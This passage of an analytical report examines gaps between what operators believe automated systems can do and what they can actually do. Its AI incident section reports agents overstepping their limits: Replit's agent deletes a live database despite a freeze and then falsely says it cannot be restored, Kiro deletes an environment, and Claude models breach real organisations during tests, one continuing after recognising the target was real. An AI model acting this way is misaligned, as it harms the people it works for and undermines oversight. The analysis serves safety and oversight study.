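| Total confirmed | 778 | 413 |
| Average per student | 12 | 6 |
| Share that students said they would correct | 30 per cent | 15 per cent |

Every student had at least one confirmed mistake. A mistake meant a mismatch involving one kind of information and one audience, and the 1,191 mistakes filled about 38 per cent of the 3,120 cells in the 65 grids. Unwanted exposure was most common with strangers, and unwanted hiding with friends.

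The grid recorded what students wanted to be visible rather than what they believed was visible, so a student could have wanted a post hidden while knowing that others could see it. This is unlikely as a general explanation, because nearly all of the students said in response to the first question that their settings matched their attitude. However, that question covered the settings as a whole, not individual posts. Some students had probably forgotten an old post.

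An earlier survey by Acquisti and Gross, which Madejski and colleagues describe, did ask about beliefs. In 2006 it compared what 209 Facebook users thought others could see of their profiles with what was actually visible. Seventy-seven per cent were broadly right, 8 per cent were sharing more than they thought and 11 per cent less. The two results are compatible, because people can have a good general idea of what a system does and still be mistaken about many particular cases. The earlier survey asked about the visibility of a profile, on a simpler site, while the later study gave each student dozens of chances to be wrong.

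The method may have missed some mistakes, because the program picked out only posts that contained its keywords. It may also have encouraged students to confirm others, because it showed them a post with the awkward word in bold and asked whether they minded. Students said they would leave 76 per cent of the confirmed mistakes as they were, which suggests that many did not matter much to them. A researcher could test belief more strictly with tasks like those in *Oops, I Did it Again*, where Egelman, Oates and Krishnamurthi (2011) asked Facebook users to set up sharing rules that the site's settings could not express, and watched whether the users realised this without a hint.

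The Columbia students were young volunteers from one university, and Facebook has since changed its settings. Unlike the administrators whom Bauer and colleagues interviewed, each student both decided the policy and entered it. The policy covered information about the student's own life, and no colleague could change the settings in between. The mismatches therefore arose without the coordination problems that Ralf and Fred faced.

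## Incident reports: AI agents with wider access than their operators believed

The Columbia students could control Facebook only through its settings. Someone who runs an AI agent can also tell it in ordinary language what to do and what to leave alone. They may mistake such an instruction for a setting. Since 2025, companies and their customers have reported several incidents in which agents deleted or broke into systems that the people in charge thought were protected or out of reach.

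### Instructions and permissions

An agent works in a loop. The language model receives text, including its instructions and the results of earlier steps, and produces a request to use a tool, such as a database query. Software outside the model sends the request with a credential, such as a password or access key. The database checks what the credential permits and replies, and the reply goes back to the model as more text.

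| What the operator sets | What happens if the model requests a forbidden action |
|---|---|
| Tools | The agent has no tool that can carry it out |
| Credentials | The system that receives the request refuses it |
| Network access | The request never arrives |
| Approval step | The software waits for a person to agree |
| Written instructions | The action goes ahead |

The first four rows help determine the agent's *configured authority*, but an instruction such as "do not change anything" does not. It affects only which requests the model is likely to produce, so it may make a change much less likely while removing nothing from E. If the owner assumes her instruction has removed the agent's ability to make changes, the agent has *unrecognised authority*.

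If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disregarding an instruction each time it applies, the chance of at least one violation in 2,000 such actions is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent, assuming the actions are independent. An agent cannot change a database through a read-only credential, however long it runs, provided that the database enforces the restriction. Instructions are still useful because no permission setting can express a request such as "delete only the files that look out of date".

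### Replit's deleted database, July 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which creates software from plain-language descriptions. He had declared a "code and action freeze", during which the agent was supposed to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

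SaaStr admits it never imagined that its test version and its live data would share a database. This was Replit's standard setup at the time, so nobody had misconfigured anything. An agent that could alter test records could also delete live ones. At least one other customer had known this for months and had set up a separate database with another provider.

The code freeze was only an instruction to the agent. SaaStr says Lemkin gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes the same number from a video in which he also described other errors, including a database of 4,000 invented people, so it is unclear which instruction he repeated eleven times. By 20 July he understood that he could not enforce the freeze, and wrote that users of such services had no way to do so. He also wrote that the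 agent had broken the freeze again seconds after that post.

The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not restore the data, but he later found that the restore function worked. According to SaaStr, the agent lacked access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. A faulty manual, like those for the 737 MAX, has a fixed set of errors, but an agent can make a new false statement about its own platform whenever a user asks. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such an answer.

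The agent's explanation of the deletion is no more reliable. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's message that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but the model generated that message afterwards, in reply to Lemkin's questions, so it is not a record of what led to the deletion.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it "should never be possible". The company began separating development and live databases automatically, improved its restore function and gave the agent access to the documentation. According to Replit's current guide, a published app uses the live database while the editor uses the development one. The separation replaces an instruction to the agent with a hard limit. Replit also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing code, though SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze.

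The public learned of the incident immediately because Lemkin was posting about his project as he worked. The Stack pointed out that he had not published his full prompts and questioned whether the database was really in production. SaaStr does say it was still building the app. But Masad also called the database the production database, so the company and its customer agree on the central facts.

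### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

The Financial Times first reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had played a part in a December 2025 outage. Rosner-Uddin (2026), in *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, cited four people familiar with the matter who said engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had allowed Kiro to make certain changes. Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed the permissions of a misconfigured role.

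| Point | Rosner-Uddin and his sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped working | One system that customers use, for 13 hours | AWS Cost Explorer, which tracks spending, in one of 39 regions |
| What Kiro did | Chose to delete its working environment and recreate it | No description |
| Cause | Engineers let the agent act without intervening | User error, which could have had the same result with any tool or by hand |
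| A second AWS outage involving AI | Yes | "Entirely false" |

The two accounts conflict less than a reader of the rebuttal might think. Amazon did not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, and GeekWire notes that the original article already included Amazon's explanation. An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the disagreement about that event is over which division it affected.

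They also disagree about how serious the outage was. Amazon called it "extremely limited" and said no customer had asked about it. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, replies that it took down Cost Explorer for all of AWS's mainland China division, and that the phrase "one of 39 regions" obscures this. Quinn advises companies on their AWS bills and often criticizes Amazon's publicity.

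The only published evidence of what anyone believed is Amazon's remark, quoted by The Stack, that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon does not say who expected narrower permissions. If it was the engineer, Kiro had unrecognised authority, because it was using permissions she did not know she had.

Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, according to Amazon's reply in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Either someone approved the deletion or this step was not operating. If an engineer read the request and approved it, she knew what Kiro was about to do, though she may have misjudged the effects. If the engineers expected a request that never came, they were relying on an *assumed function*. A senior employee said that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests that nobody approved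 the deletion but does not show whether they had expected to be asked.

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. In a March 2026 statement about separate retail site outages, Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. The denial is consistent with the peer review rule if the rule applies to all production access, with or without AI.

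One of the retail outages did involve an AI tool. An engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer made the change, so the tool needed no authority over the system.

### Security tests that reached real companies, 2026

AI companies test new models' hacking ability by having them attack fictional organisations on closed networks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had left such a network and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

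In each case, the prompt stated that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. They belonged to an environment run by Anthropic's testing partner Irregular. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed. These explanations differ slightly, because a misunderstanding would mean the companies had different ideas about the connection or about who was meant to close it, whereas an unnoticed misconfiguration could leave both with the same false belief.

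The prompt included the operators' mistaken belief that the models had no internet access. Telling a model this does not disconnect the machine, just as telling it not to delete a database does not prevent the deletion. In these tests, the false statement also gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

| Model | What it reached | What it did when there were signs that the target was real |
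|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target, including several hundred rows of live data | Its written reasoning recognised this in all four runs, but it continued the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran a harmful software package it had published, and further systems at one security company | Its reasoning raised the possibility early, then dismissed it and did not reconsider |
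| An internal research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Its reasoning concluded that the target was real, and it stopped |

The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything. Anthropic had held the evidence in its records for up to three months, much as Latour Trading held execution reports that would have revealed its faulty orders.

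Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to the incidents. Accident files rarely include a total like this. The overall rate does not measure how often a model breaks into a real system when it has an open connection and cannot reach its intended target, as happened in two of the three incidents. That rate could be far higher.

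Anthropic says it will monitor test records continuously and check its vendors more rigorously. It also thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed the systems they were allowed to attack. That may be right, and a clearer prompt is easy to write, but it would only be an instruction, and the models would still have internet access until someone closed the connection.

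Meta and Google have disclosed similar cases. Meta attributed its case to Irregular, and Google's case involved three companies. If Anthropic's and Meta's cases both came from how Irregular set up its machines, they are partly evidence about one supplier and should not count as two independent failures by AI companies.

### Is "misconfiguration" a sufficient explanation?

Amazon describes the Kiro outage as "user error" and "not AI". Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its makers intend). It concedes that the distinction is not perfectly sharp. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, also treats the Anthropic case mainly as a failure of containment.

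Critics reply that having access does not explain why the system used it. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error as Kiro, but points out that an AI agent made it. Quinn objects that Amazon credits AI when a project succeeds and blames people when one fails. An analyst quoted by TechTarget says that some of his clients' developers give AI tools too much latitude because they are under pressure to deliver faster. If he is right, whoever sets the deadlines is partly responsible.

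The probability of harm is the product of two factors:

P(harm) = P(access is open) × P(harmful action | access is open)

The companies emphasise the first factor, and the critics emphasise the second. Either side can be right about its factor without the other being wrong. Amazon's point that any tool could have caused the outage shows only that the role was too broad. To show that Kiro's conduct made no difference, Amazon would need evidence that an engineer with the same role and task would have been just as likely to delete the environment.

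Researchers could test this by building an isolated copy of the system, leaving the faulty permissions in place and repeating the task many times with Kiro, other models and experienced engineers. If nearly all of them deleted the environment, the permissions and the task would explain the outage. If Kiro often deleted it and the engineers hardly ever did, Kiro's conduct would be part of the explanation too. For the security tests, researchers could also correct the prompt and see whether the model still attacked real systems. They would need the original prompts, permissions, action logs and approval records.

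Amazon's statement includes none of these. In July, Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript. It was also discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR would have access to all the transcripts.

The shared database in the Replit case was part of the normal design, so "misconfiguration" is the wrong word for it. That design made the deletion possible, but the agent also acted against an instruction to change nothing. The Kiro case remains undecided on the existing evidence.

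In the Anthropic case, the false prompt largely explains what the models did before they encountered signs that the targets were real. It explains their later behaviour less well, because all three models had received the same false information and only one stopped. However, the scenarios differed, and Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison. Opus 4.7 continued in all four runs of a single scenario, so its behaviour was probably not a fluke, though something about that scenario may have encouraged it. Anthropic says that Mythos 5's efforts to publish the package fell short of ideal, whatever the model believed about its environment.

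Most of these accounts come from the companies involved. Amazon and Anthropic both sell the systems they describe, and a wrong setting is a less damaging explanation than a flaw in the model, which could affect every customer. Press coverage adds little independent confirmation. Hamit's Anadolu Agency report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) both rely on Anthropic's own post. The Financial Times had independent sources, but they were anonymous, and some Amazon employees already doubted the company's push for AI coding tools.

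A company's statements deserve more weight when they hurt the company. Anthropic had little to gain by reporting that Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. Its observation that the newest model behaved best deserves less weight, because it could help Anthropic sell newer models and rests on a single run.

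## Explanations of why the gap lasts after deployment

Knight Capital went seven years without discovering that Power Peg's counter no longer worked, and Latour Trading went 15 months without discovering that its orders were faulty. Neither found out until a loss or a regulator's question led it to check. Most explanations of why operators hold a false belief about a system for so long come from research on accidents in general, so they need testing against cases in which the belief itself was the problem.

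### Unused functions

Operators learn much of what they know about a system by watching it work, and a function that never runs gives them nothing to watch. Suppose that something activates a *dormant function* at random, on average r times a year, and that operators discover the function the first time it runs. The chance that they still have not discovered it after t years is

exp(−rt)

With r = 0.1, or once in ten years on average, and t = 9, this is exp(−0.9), or about 41 per cent. If staff also review the system every year, and each review has an independent chance q of finding the function, the chance falls to

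exp(−rt) × (1 − q)ᵗ

A yearly review with a 50 per cent chance of finding the function (q = 0.5) reduces the figure to 0.08 per cent after nine years. If the review excludes unused functions, q is zero and the figure stays at 41 per cent, however thorough the rest of the review is. These numbers are illustrative, since the records of the cases don't include values for r or q. Knight's review of its listed controls probably had a q near zero for missing controls.

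If this explanation is right, false beliefs about functions that rarely run should last longest. Sarter and Woods's simulator experiment offers some support, since experience helped pilots much more with programming a descent than with abandoning a take-off.

The formula holds only if activations are random, but in practice they often follow a change. Power Peg ran because Knight reused its flag, so its r was close to zero for years and then jumped one morning. Nine years without incident were therefore poor evidence that the code was harmless. The formula also holds only if people learn of a function when it runs. Latour's faulty code ran for months without anyone noticing, and MCAS activated on the Lion Air flight before the first crash, but the crew had no way to identify it. In such cases, r should include only the activations that someone notices and understands.

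By August 2017, Boeing had found that a sensor alert was missing from the 737 MAX, but it did not tell the airlines. Lack of feedback therefore cannot explain why airlines continued to believe after that date that the planes had the alert.

### Latent conditions

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, thought that faults last because an accident needs several at once. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) separates active failures from latent ones. Active failures are errors with an immediate effect, usually made by front-line staff such as pilots. Latent failures are decisions or actions whose damage may lie dormant for a long time, until a local trigger such as a technical fault brings it out. Designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff are the most likely to create them. Reason later changed the term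 to "latent conditions", according to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020).

In a well-defended system, each contributing factor is necessary for an accident and none is sufficient, so most bad decisions have no visible effect for years. The defences also make the system opaque to the people who control it. Much of the time, operators only monitor the system, and they learn little about what lies behind the automatic protection.

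Reason expected accidents to become more likely as latent failures accumulate. To show that these failures matter, he cited an analysis of 180 significant events that nuclear power plants reported in 1983 and 1984. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations traced the events to 387 root causes, and by Reason's reckoning operators had initiated only about 8 per cent of them. Deficient procedures or documentation made up 43 per cent of the human performance problems, or about 22 per cent of all root causes. This matters for authority gaps because operators get many of their beliefs from documents. But the analysis covered only events that went wrong, so it cannot show that plants with worse documents had more such events.

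The theory fits the 737 MAX, where relying on one sensor did no harm until a sensor failed, and Knight, where moving the counter did no harm until someone reused the flag. It does not fit Latour, whose fault produced improper orders from the start. The theory also describes weaknesses more than beliefs. A weakness can be latent even when people know of it, and Citigroup's auditors had reported one in 2020. Explaining an authority gap therefore also requires a reason why people did not find out about the weakness or did not pass on what they knew.

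### Normalisation of deviance

Sometimes operators do get warnings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for how people gradually come to accept a departure from what they expected because it does no apparent harm. She developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, when eroded rubber seals called O-rings failed and all seven crew members died. NASA knew about the erosion, and engineers had seen signs of it in 14 of the previous 24 missions, according to *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023).

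Vaughan first looked for managers who had broken rules, but found that NASA had a clear decision procedure and consistently followed it, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Following the rules added to people's confidence because they believed they had done everything possible to make the flight safe.

A second shuttle, Columbia, broke apart in 2003 after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing. Foam had also come off on earlier flights. Vaughan's *System Effects* compares the two losses and describes three kinds of warning that failed to alarm the engineers.

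| Warning | What the engineers saw | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Damage on one flight, then less or none on the next | They had fixed the problem |
| Weak | Damage beyond the accepted range, in unprecedented circumstances | It was unlikely to happen again |
| Routine | The same damage on flight after flight | The shuttle was behaving as predicted |

A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. If each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster (an invented figure), the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be 0.96²⁴, or about 38 per cent.

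Researchers have run experiments to test the theory's implication that a near miss can make people less careful. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, proposed that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer. In one experiment, they showed two groups failure data and gave only one group an extra paragraph about near misses. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes their later work with Matthew Cronin, which found that people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger of the next hazardous situation and take more risk. These studies support the mechanism better than any accident report could, though participants in an experiment have less at stake than an engineer before a launch.

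Citigroup's basket order partly fits the theory, because nobody at the bank monitored whether traders were right to override warnings. Knight's e-mails fit less well, because staff had not read the warnings and so could not have come to accept them. The theory does not explain the false beliefs of the Lion Air pilots, who had never received a warning about MCAS. It was also designed for a slightly different problem. NASA staff knew about the O-rings and the foam but misjudged the risk, which is closer to over-trust than to unrecognised authority.

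The wider literature contains few tests of normalisation of deviance. Sedlar and colleagues reviewed 33 papers on high-risk industries and found the field mostly conceptual. They excluded finance because people there may have different motives for departing from rules, so applying the idea to a bank is an extrapolation. Patient Safety Solutions, describing a 2025 review of research on surgery, notes that some writers use "normalisation of deviance" and "production pressure" as synonyms. Writers who use the terms this way cannot use one to explain the other.

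### Practical drift, and work as planned

People also depart from procedures on ordinary days, even when there is no warning to ignore. Scott Snook called this "practical drift" in *Friendly Fire* (2000), his book about American fighter pilots who shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. Each group in an organisation adjusts the written procedure to suit its own work but assumes that the others still follow the original rules. This causes no trouble while the groups work separately, but it does when they suddenly depend on one another. Larouzee links the drift metaphor to the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who saw people as highly adaptive, often with good results and sometimes with bad ones.

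Drift can create an authority gap even if nobody changes the code. Uber's ATG, for example, relied on its operators to watch the road while some of them were using their phones. Drift does not explain the gap with MCAS, because Boeing's managers expanded the system's authority in one decision on a known date.

The related terms "work-as-imagined" (how people assume work should be done) and "work-as-done" (how people actually do it) describe the difference between plan and practice at a single moment (the aviation safety magazine HindSight, 2017). In *Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective*, Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen (2023) examined this difference in two projects to automate oil and gas drilling. They interviewed 27 professionals, including system operators, suppliers and human-factors experts.

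Operators found it hard to understand what the automation was doing and why, and could lose track of what it would do next. When a system reached its operating limits, it switched itself off, and operators had to decide what to do despite a poor understanding of the situation. They also left systems off when they could have used them. They may have underestimated what the automation could do, or simply not trusted it.

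Developers in turn had false beliefs about the operators. Some suppliers said nobody would need training once the robots arrived. In an earlier project, a developer built a pipe-handling robot without enough input from its users, and the robot went back to shore because the drilling crew refused to use it.

Holen and colleagues acknowledge that they collected descriptions of work rather than observing it. Many of the problems they found were also present from the start. Their study is therefore better evidence that practice differs from plans than that practice drifts, because showing drift would require observations at two dates. They do identify a reason such gaps last, which is that the petroleum industry has no established system for gathering and analysing minor incidents with automation.

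A company can look for drift before an accident by regularly comparing its procedures with what people do. One of the drilling projects came close to this when it sent a team to the rigs to find out how crews used and understood the system. But finding a problem does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. Wiig's *How Harnessing Patient Voice Can Identify Drift towards Boundaries of Acceptable Performance* cites inquiries into English maternity services, where similar failures kept happening despite warnings from families and staff.

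### Divided knowledge and staff turnover

An organisation's staff can collectively know everything about a system without any one of them understanding it. Vaughan calls one form of this "structural secrecy", in which the organisation's structure hides how serious a problem is from the people responsible for oversight, even though nobody is deliberately concealing it. For example, NASA held a formal review before each launch in which specialists were meant to challenge the engineers' assessments of risk. The reviewers depended on the project groups for their information, so at each level they passed the groups' conclusions upwards and confirmed the assessments they were supposed to test.

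At Boeing, too, the MAX's chief project engineer approved the MCAS redesign without knowing that the system could activate repeatedly. Latour depended on an engineer at its parent company who could not tell that his change affected Latour's orders.

When staff leave, they take their knowledge of the system with them. Suppose, for illustration, that 15 per cent of staff leave each year and only one person understands a certain function. The chance that this person remains after nine years is 0.85⁹, or about 23 per cent. If three people understand it and leave independently, the chance that at least one remains is about 55 per cent, and a colleague would still have to know whom to ask. Turnover also brings in people who never had the knowledge. In the drilling projects, crew rotations and staff shortages led companies to send untrained people offshore to use the systems.

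If divided knowledge is the cause, gaps should be most common at the boundaries between teams or firms, and should widen when experienced people leave. An employer could check the first prediction before anything goes wrong by asking people on both sides of a boundary the same question about what the system can do. The cases contain little evidence about the second. For instance, the idea that Knight lost its knowledge of the moved counter when an employee left is only a guess.

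Divided knowledge cannot explain the Columbia University students' mistakes on Facebook, because each student worked alone. It also does not explain by itself why some gaps last for years while others close in a week, since every large organisation divides its knowledge.

### The cost of a correction

Sometimes people know a description is wrong but don't correct it. Reason explains why organisations tend to favour production when it competes with safety for money and staff. Spending on production has fairly certain results and brings quick, clear feedback. Feedback on safety is mostly negative, intermittent and often deceptive, and it may become compelling only after a major accident. Correcting a manual or deleting old code is a typical safety expense, because it costs money now and, if it works, the result is only that no accident happens.

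Suppose a correction costs $200,000 and would prevent a $460 million loss like Knight's. A manager who puts the chance of that loss at 1 in 1,000 a year expects to save $460,000 a year, so the correction is worth making. If she puts it at 1 in 10,000, the expected saving is $46,000 a year, and she has no financial reason to act if she plans to change jobs in three years. If she doesn't know that the function exists, she makes no estimate. Incentives can therefore explain why people leave a known gap open, and perhaps why they don't look for others, but not how the false belief arose.

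Organizations may also leave the gap in place to save money and time. Boeing wanted to avoid training costs and put off repairing the sensor alert until 2020, and developers leave feature flags in place because removing them takes time. NASA was also under pressure to keep to its schedule, but according to Vaughan it always stopped flying to correct a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct. It did not give up time and money to fully analyze ambiguous problems. Such pressure seems to do the most damage when people are unsure how serious a problem is.

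The gap can also last because organisations fix a problem only where it appeared. Reason, following the sociologist Ron Westrum, calls this repair, and distinguishes it from reform, in which an organisation looks for the same problem elsewhere. Knight made a repair when it added a checklist item after its 2011 trading error. Reforms can fail too. After the Challenger accident, NASA set up a new safety office but did not give it the direct authority that the official inquiry had called for, and local safety offices were still funded by the activities they oversaw.

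Expense and effort do not fully explain why the gap lasts, because people do not always promptly make corrections that require little of either. OpenLDAP's developers declined to mention in the manual a limit that could crash the program, although adding a sentence would have taken almost no effort. Citigroup had already built the missing basket limit for its New York desk, so extending it to London was probably cheap compared with the $48 million loss.

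### Explanations that fit any accident

The hindsight objection to "mode confusion" also applies to these explanations, because an investigator can find plenty of latent conditions, accepted warnings and cost savings in a large organisation. In *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*, Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004) criticise the "tenacious and dogmatic search for latent conditions" in transport investigations. They warn that this search can become a witch-hunt when ordinary human error was the main cause, in a passage that Larouzee quotes.

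The title refers to Reason's best-known diagram, the Swiss cheese model, which shows a system's defences as slices of cheese and an accident as an arrow passing through holes in all of them. Reason conceded in 2006 that the model is "irrefutable by standard scientific methods", and said he had never intended it to be scientific in that sense. Its users also disagree about what it means. Larouzee describes a study of health professionals comfortable with the model, about half of whom misread the arrow.

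Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist of industrial accidents, replies that preventing accidents does not require predicting them. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), he argues that investigators should look for failures without which the accident would not have happened, and concentrate on those that someone can control. This is a good defence of the model as a guide to repairs, but it helps less in explaining why a gap lasted because, as Hopkins points out, every accident has infinitely many causes in this sense.

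Some of the explanations can be tested before an accident. Reason wrote in 1990 that his idea would fail if people could identify latent failures only afterward. He cited a study comparing safe and unsafe companies that were otherwise similar. Top managers' concern for safety best distinguished the two groups, followed by an effective safety information system. The study is stronger evidence than a set of accident reports because it includes companies with good safety records.

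Normalisation of deviance also leaves measurable traces before a disaster. Sedlar and colleagues describe a count showing that NASA staff reported fewer and fewer anomalies on shuttle missions in the years before each disaster. Reports would also decline if engineers were solving the problems, but the O-ring erosion had been getting worse. A safety team could tell which was happening by comparing report counts with the results of physical inspections.

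Lack of feedback would be the easiest explanation to test. A firm could add a harmless unused function to some of its systems, tell only a few people, and record how long the rest of the staff took to find it. If several yearly reviews missed it, the firm would have good evidence, before a real dormant function did any harm, that its q was low.

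## Rules and technical measures meant to close the gap

An organisation can close an authority gap by correcting what its operators believe (bringing U up to E) or by changing what the system can do (cutting E down to U). If the gap is an *assumed function*, the organisation can also build that function, as Uber's ATG did when it kept the Volvo's emergency braking on.

### Disclosure after the 737 MAX

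The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 is meant to improve the regulator's understanding. According to an FAA notice, section 105 requires the agency to make manufacturers of large aircraft submit "safety critical information", even where it has delegated certification work. The agency must also set milestones during certification at which it reassesses systems that have changed, according to another FAA notice. A milestone after March 2016 would have given the FAA a fixed occasion to ask about the expansion of MCAS to low speeds. In practice, whether the FAA learned of the expansion depended on somebody updating the certification plans.

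The FAA first acted on the law with a notice in November 2023. It then proposed a rule, in *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, under which manufacturers would have to keep disclosing safety-critical information after their first submission. It issued another notice, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, in March 2026. Broderick's *New FAA Policy Would Mandate 'Safety Critical' Changes As 'Major'* reports that the agency has also drafted a policy that treats any safety-critical change to an existing design as a major change.

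It will be hard to tell whether these duties work, because the public may never hear of a dangerous change that the FAA catches early. Disclosure also depends on engineers recognising what matters. Boeing's engineers had judged repeated MCAS activation no worse than a single one, so they might have left it out of an honest submission. Telling the regulator also helps pilots only if the information reaches them in a form they can use. The Ethiopian crash happened four months after Boeing sent airlines a description of MCAS.

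### Training and displays

Training changes operators' beliefs directly, but only about the situations it covers. Most of the pilots Sarter and Woods tested forgot or did not know what the autothrottle would do in an abandoned take-off, a situation they rarely met. An airline could stage one in a simulator and first ask each pilot what the automation will do. The answers would reveal false beliefs that a reading assignment leaves uncorrected. This takes simulator time, and the airline has to repeat it whenever the software changes. Training also does little to prevent inattention, as when Uber's operator in Tempe was looking at her phone despite three weeks of training.

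With a mode display, operators don't have to remember the system's state, but they still have to look at the display and work out what it means. Pilots in the simulator experiments sometimes failed to look and sometimes failed to understand what they saw. A brighter label would help only with the first problem.

Redesigned messages worked much better for the system administrators described earlier, who made almost no insecure fixes once the messages included a more detailed explanation of a refusal or a list of what each possible fix would allow. The improvement may not be as large in a cockpit, because the administrators were already looking for an explanation when the message appeared, whereas a pilot has to notice a mode change while doing something else. Showing the consequence of a state or a choice as well as its name would probably help pilots too.

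### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made overseers' understanding a design requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes systems used in employment and education. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply such a system so that the people overseeing it can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", interpret and override its output, and stop it safely with a stop button or similar procedure. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

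Article 14 does not apply yet. The EU postponed it through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mainly because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, days before the original start date of 2 August for stand-alone systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

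- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already covers.

The same amendment softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, but now have to take measures to help them develop this literacy. The European Parliament and Council cited the burden on smaller firms. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warns that oversight works only if the overseer has enough literacy, training and authority to recognise a problem. A separate article of the Act does require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

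A provider could supply excellent instructions that the overseer never reads. The simplest check would be to ask overseers to predict what the system will do in a few awkward cases and compare their answers with what it does. Article 14 does not require this test.

### Limits on algorithmic trading

AI that trades shares is not currently a high-risk use under the AI Act, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which works to align how national regulators supervise markets. The main safeguards are in an older technical standard, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6. Britain has kept this standard since leaving the EU.

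RTS 6 mostly works by reducing the authority of trading algorithms. Before a firm deploys one, it must limit the number of financial instruments traded, the price, value and number of orders, the strategy's positions, and the number of trading venues it can reach. Like the American Rule 15c3-5, the standard requires controls that can block orders before they reach the market. Several of its requirements address weaknesses in the trading cases described earlier.

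| Requirement in RTS 6 | Earlier case with the weakness |
|---|---|
| After a set number of repeated executions, the system disables itself until a designated employee re-enables it | Power Peg kept sending orders with nothing to stop it |
| Every order sent counts towards the limits immediately | Some of Knight's position limits ignored outstanding orders |
| Traders, compliance staff and risk managers hear of any change in what a system does | Latour did not learn that its parent's engineer had changed the shared code |
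| The firm reconciles its own logs with the trading venues' records | Latour did not use execution reports that showed where its orders had gone |
| Real-time alerts appear within five seconds | Knight's staff did not usually read the 97 e-mails |

The first requirement is a hard limit on the number of repetitions, which neither the original MCAS nor Power Peg controlled.

Firms must also have what the standard calls "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. Each year they must test their arrangements for shutting a system down without disrupting the market. Cancelling orders cannot undo trades already made. At its average rate of loss, Knight would still have lost about $100 million if it had stopped every order ten minutes after the opening. Somebody also has to decide to use the kill functionality, so the automatic cut-off should come first.

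The rules address firms' understanding of their algorithms through a yearly self-assessment. Risk managers review the algorithms and controls and write a validation report. Internal auditors check the report, senior managers approve it, and the firm must correct any deficiencies. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work and must stay in contact with colleagues who know them in detail.

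### Compliance with RTS 6

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls for blocking orders, and the quality of self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018. But some firms had left parts of RTS 6 out of their self-assessments, including IT outsourcing and the training of compliance staff. Compliance staff at some firms had a weak understanding of the order controls. Some firms that used other companies' algorithms did not properly understand how those algorithms had been developed.

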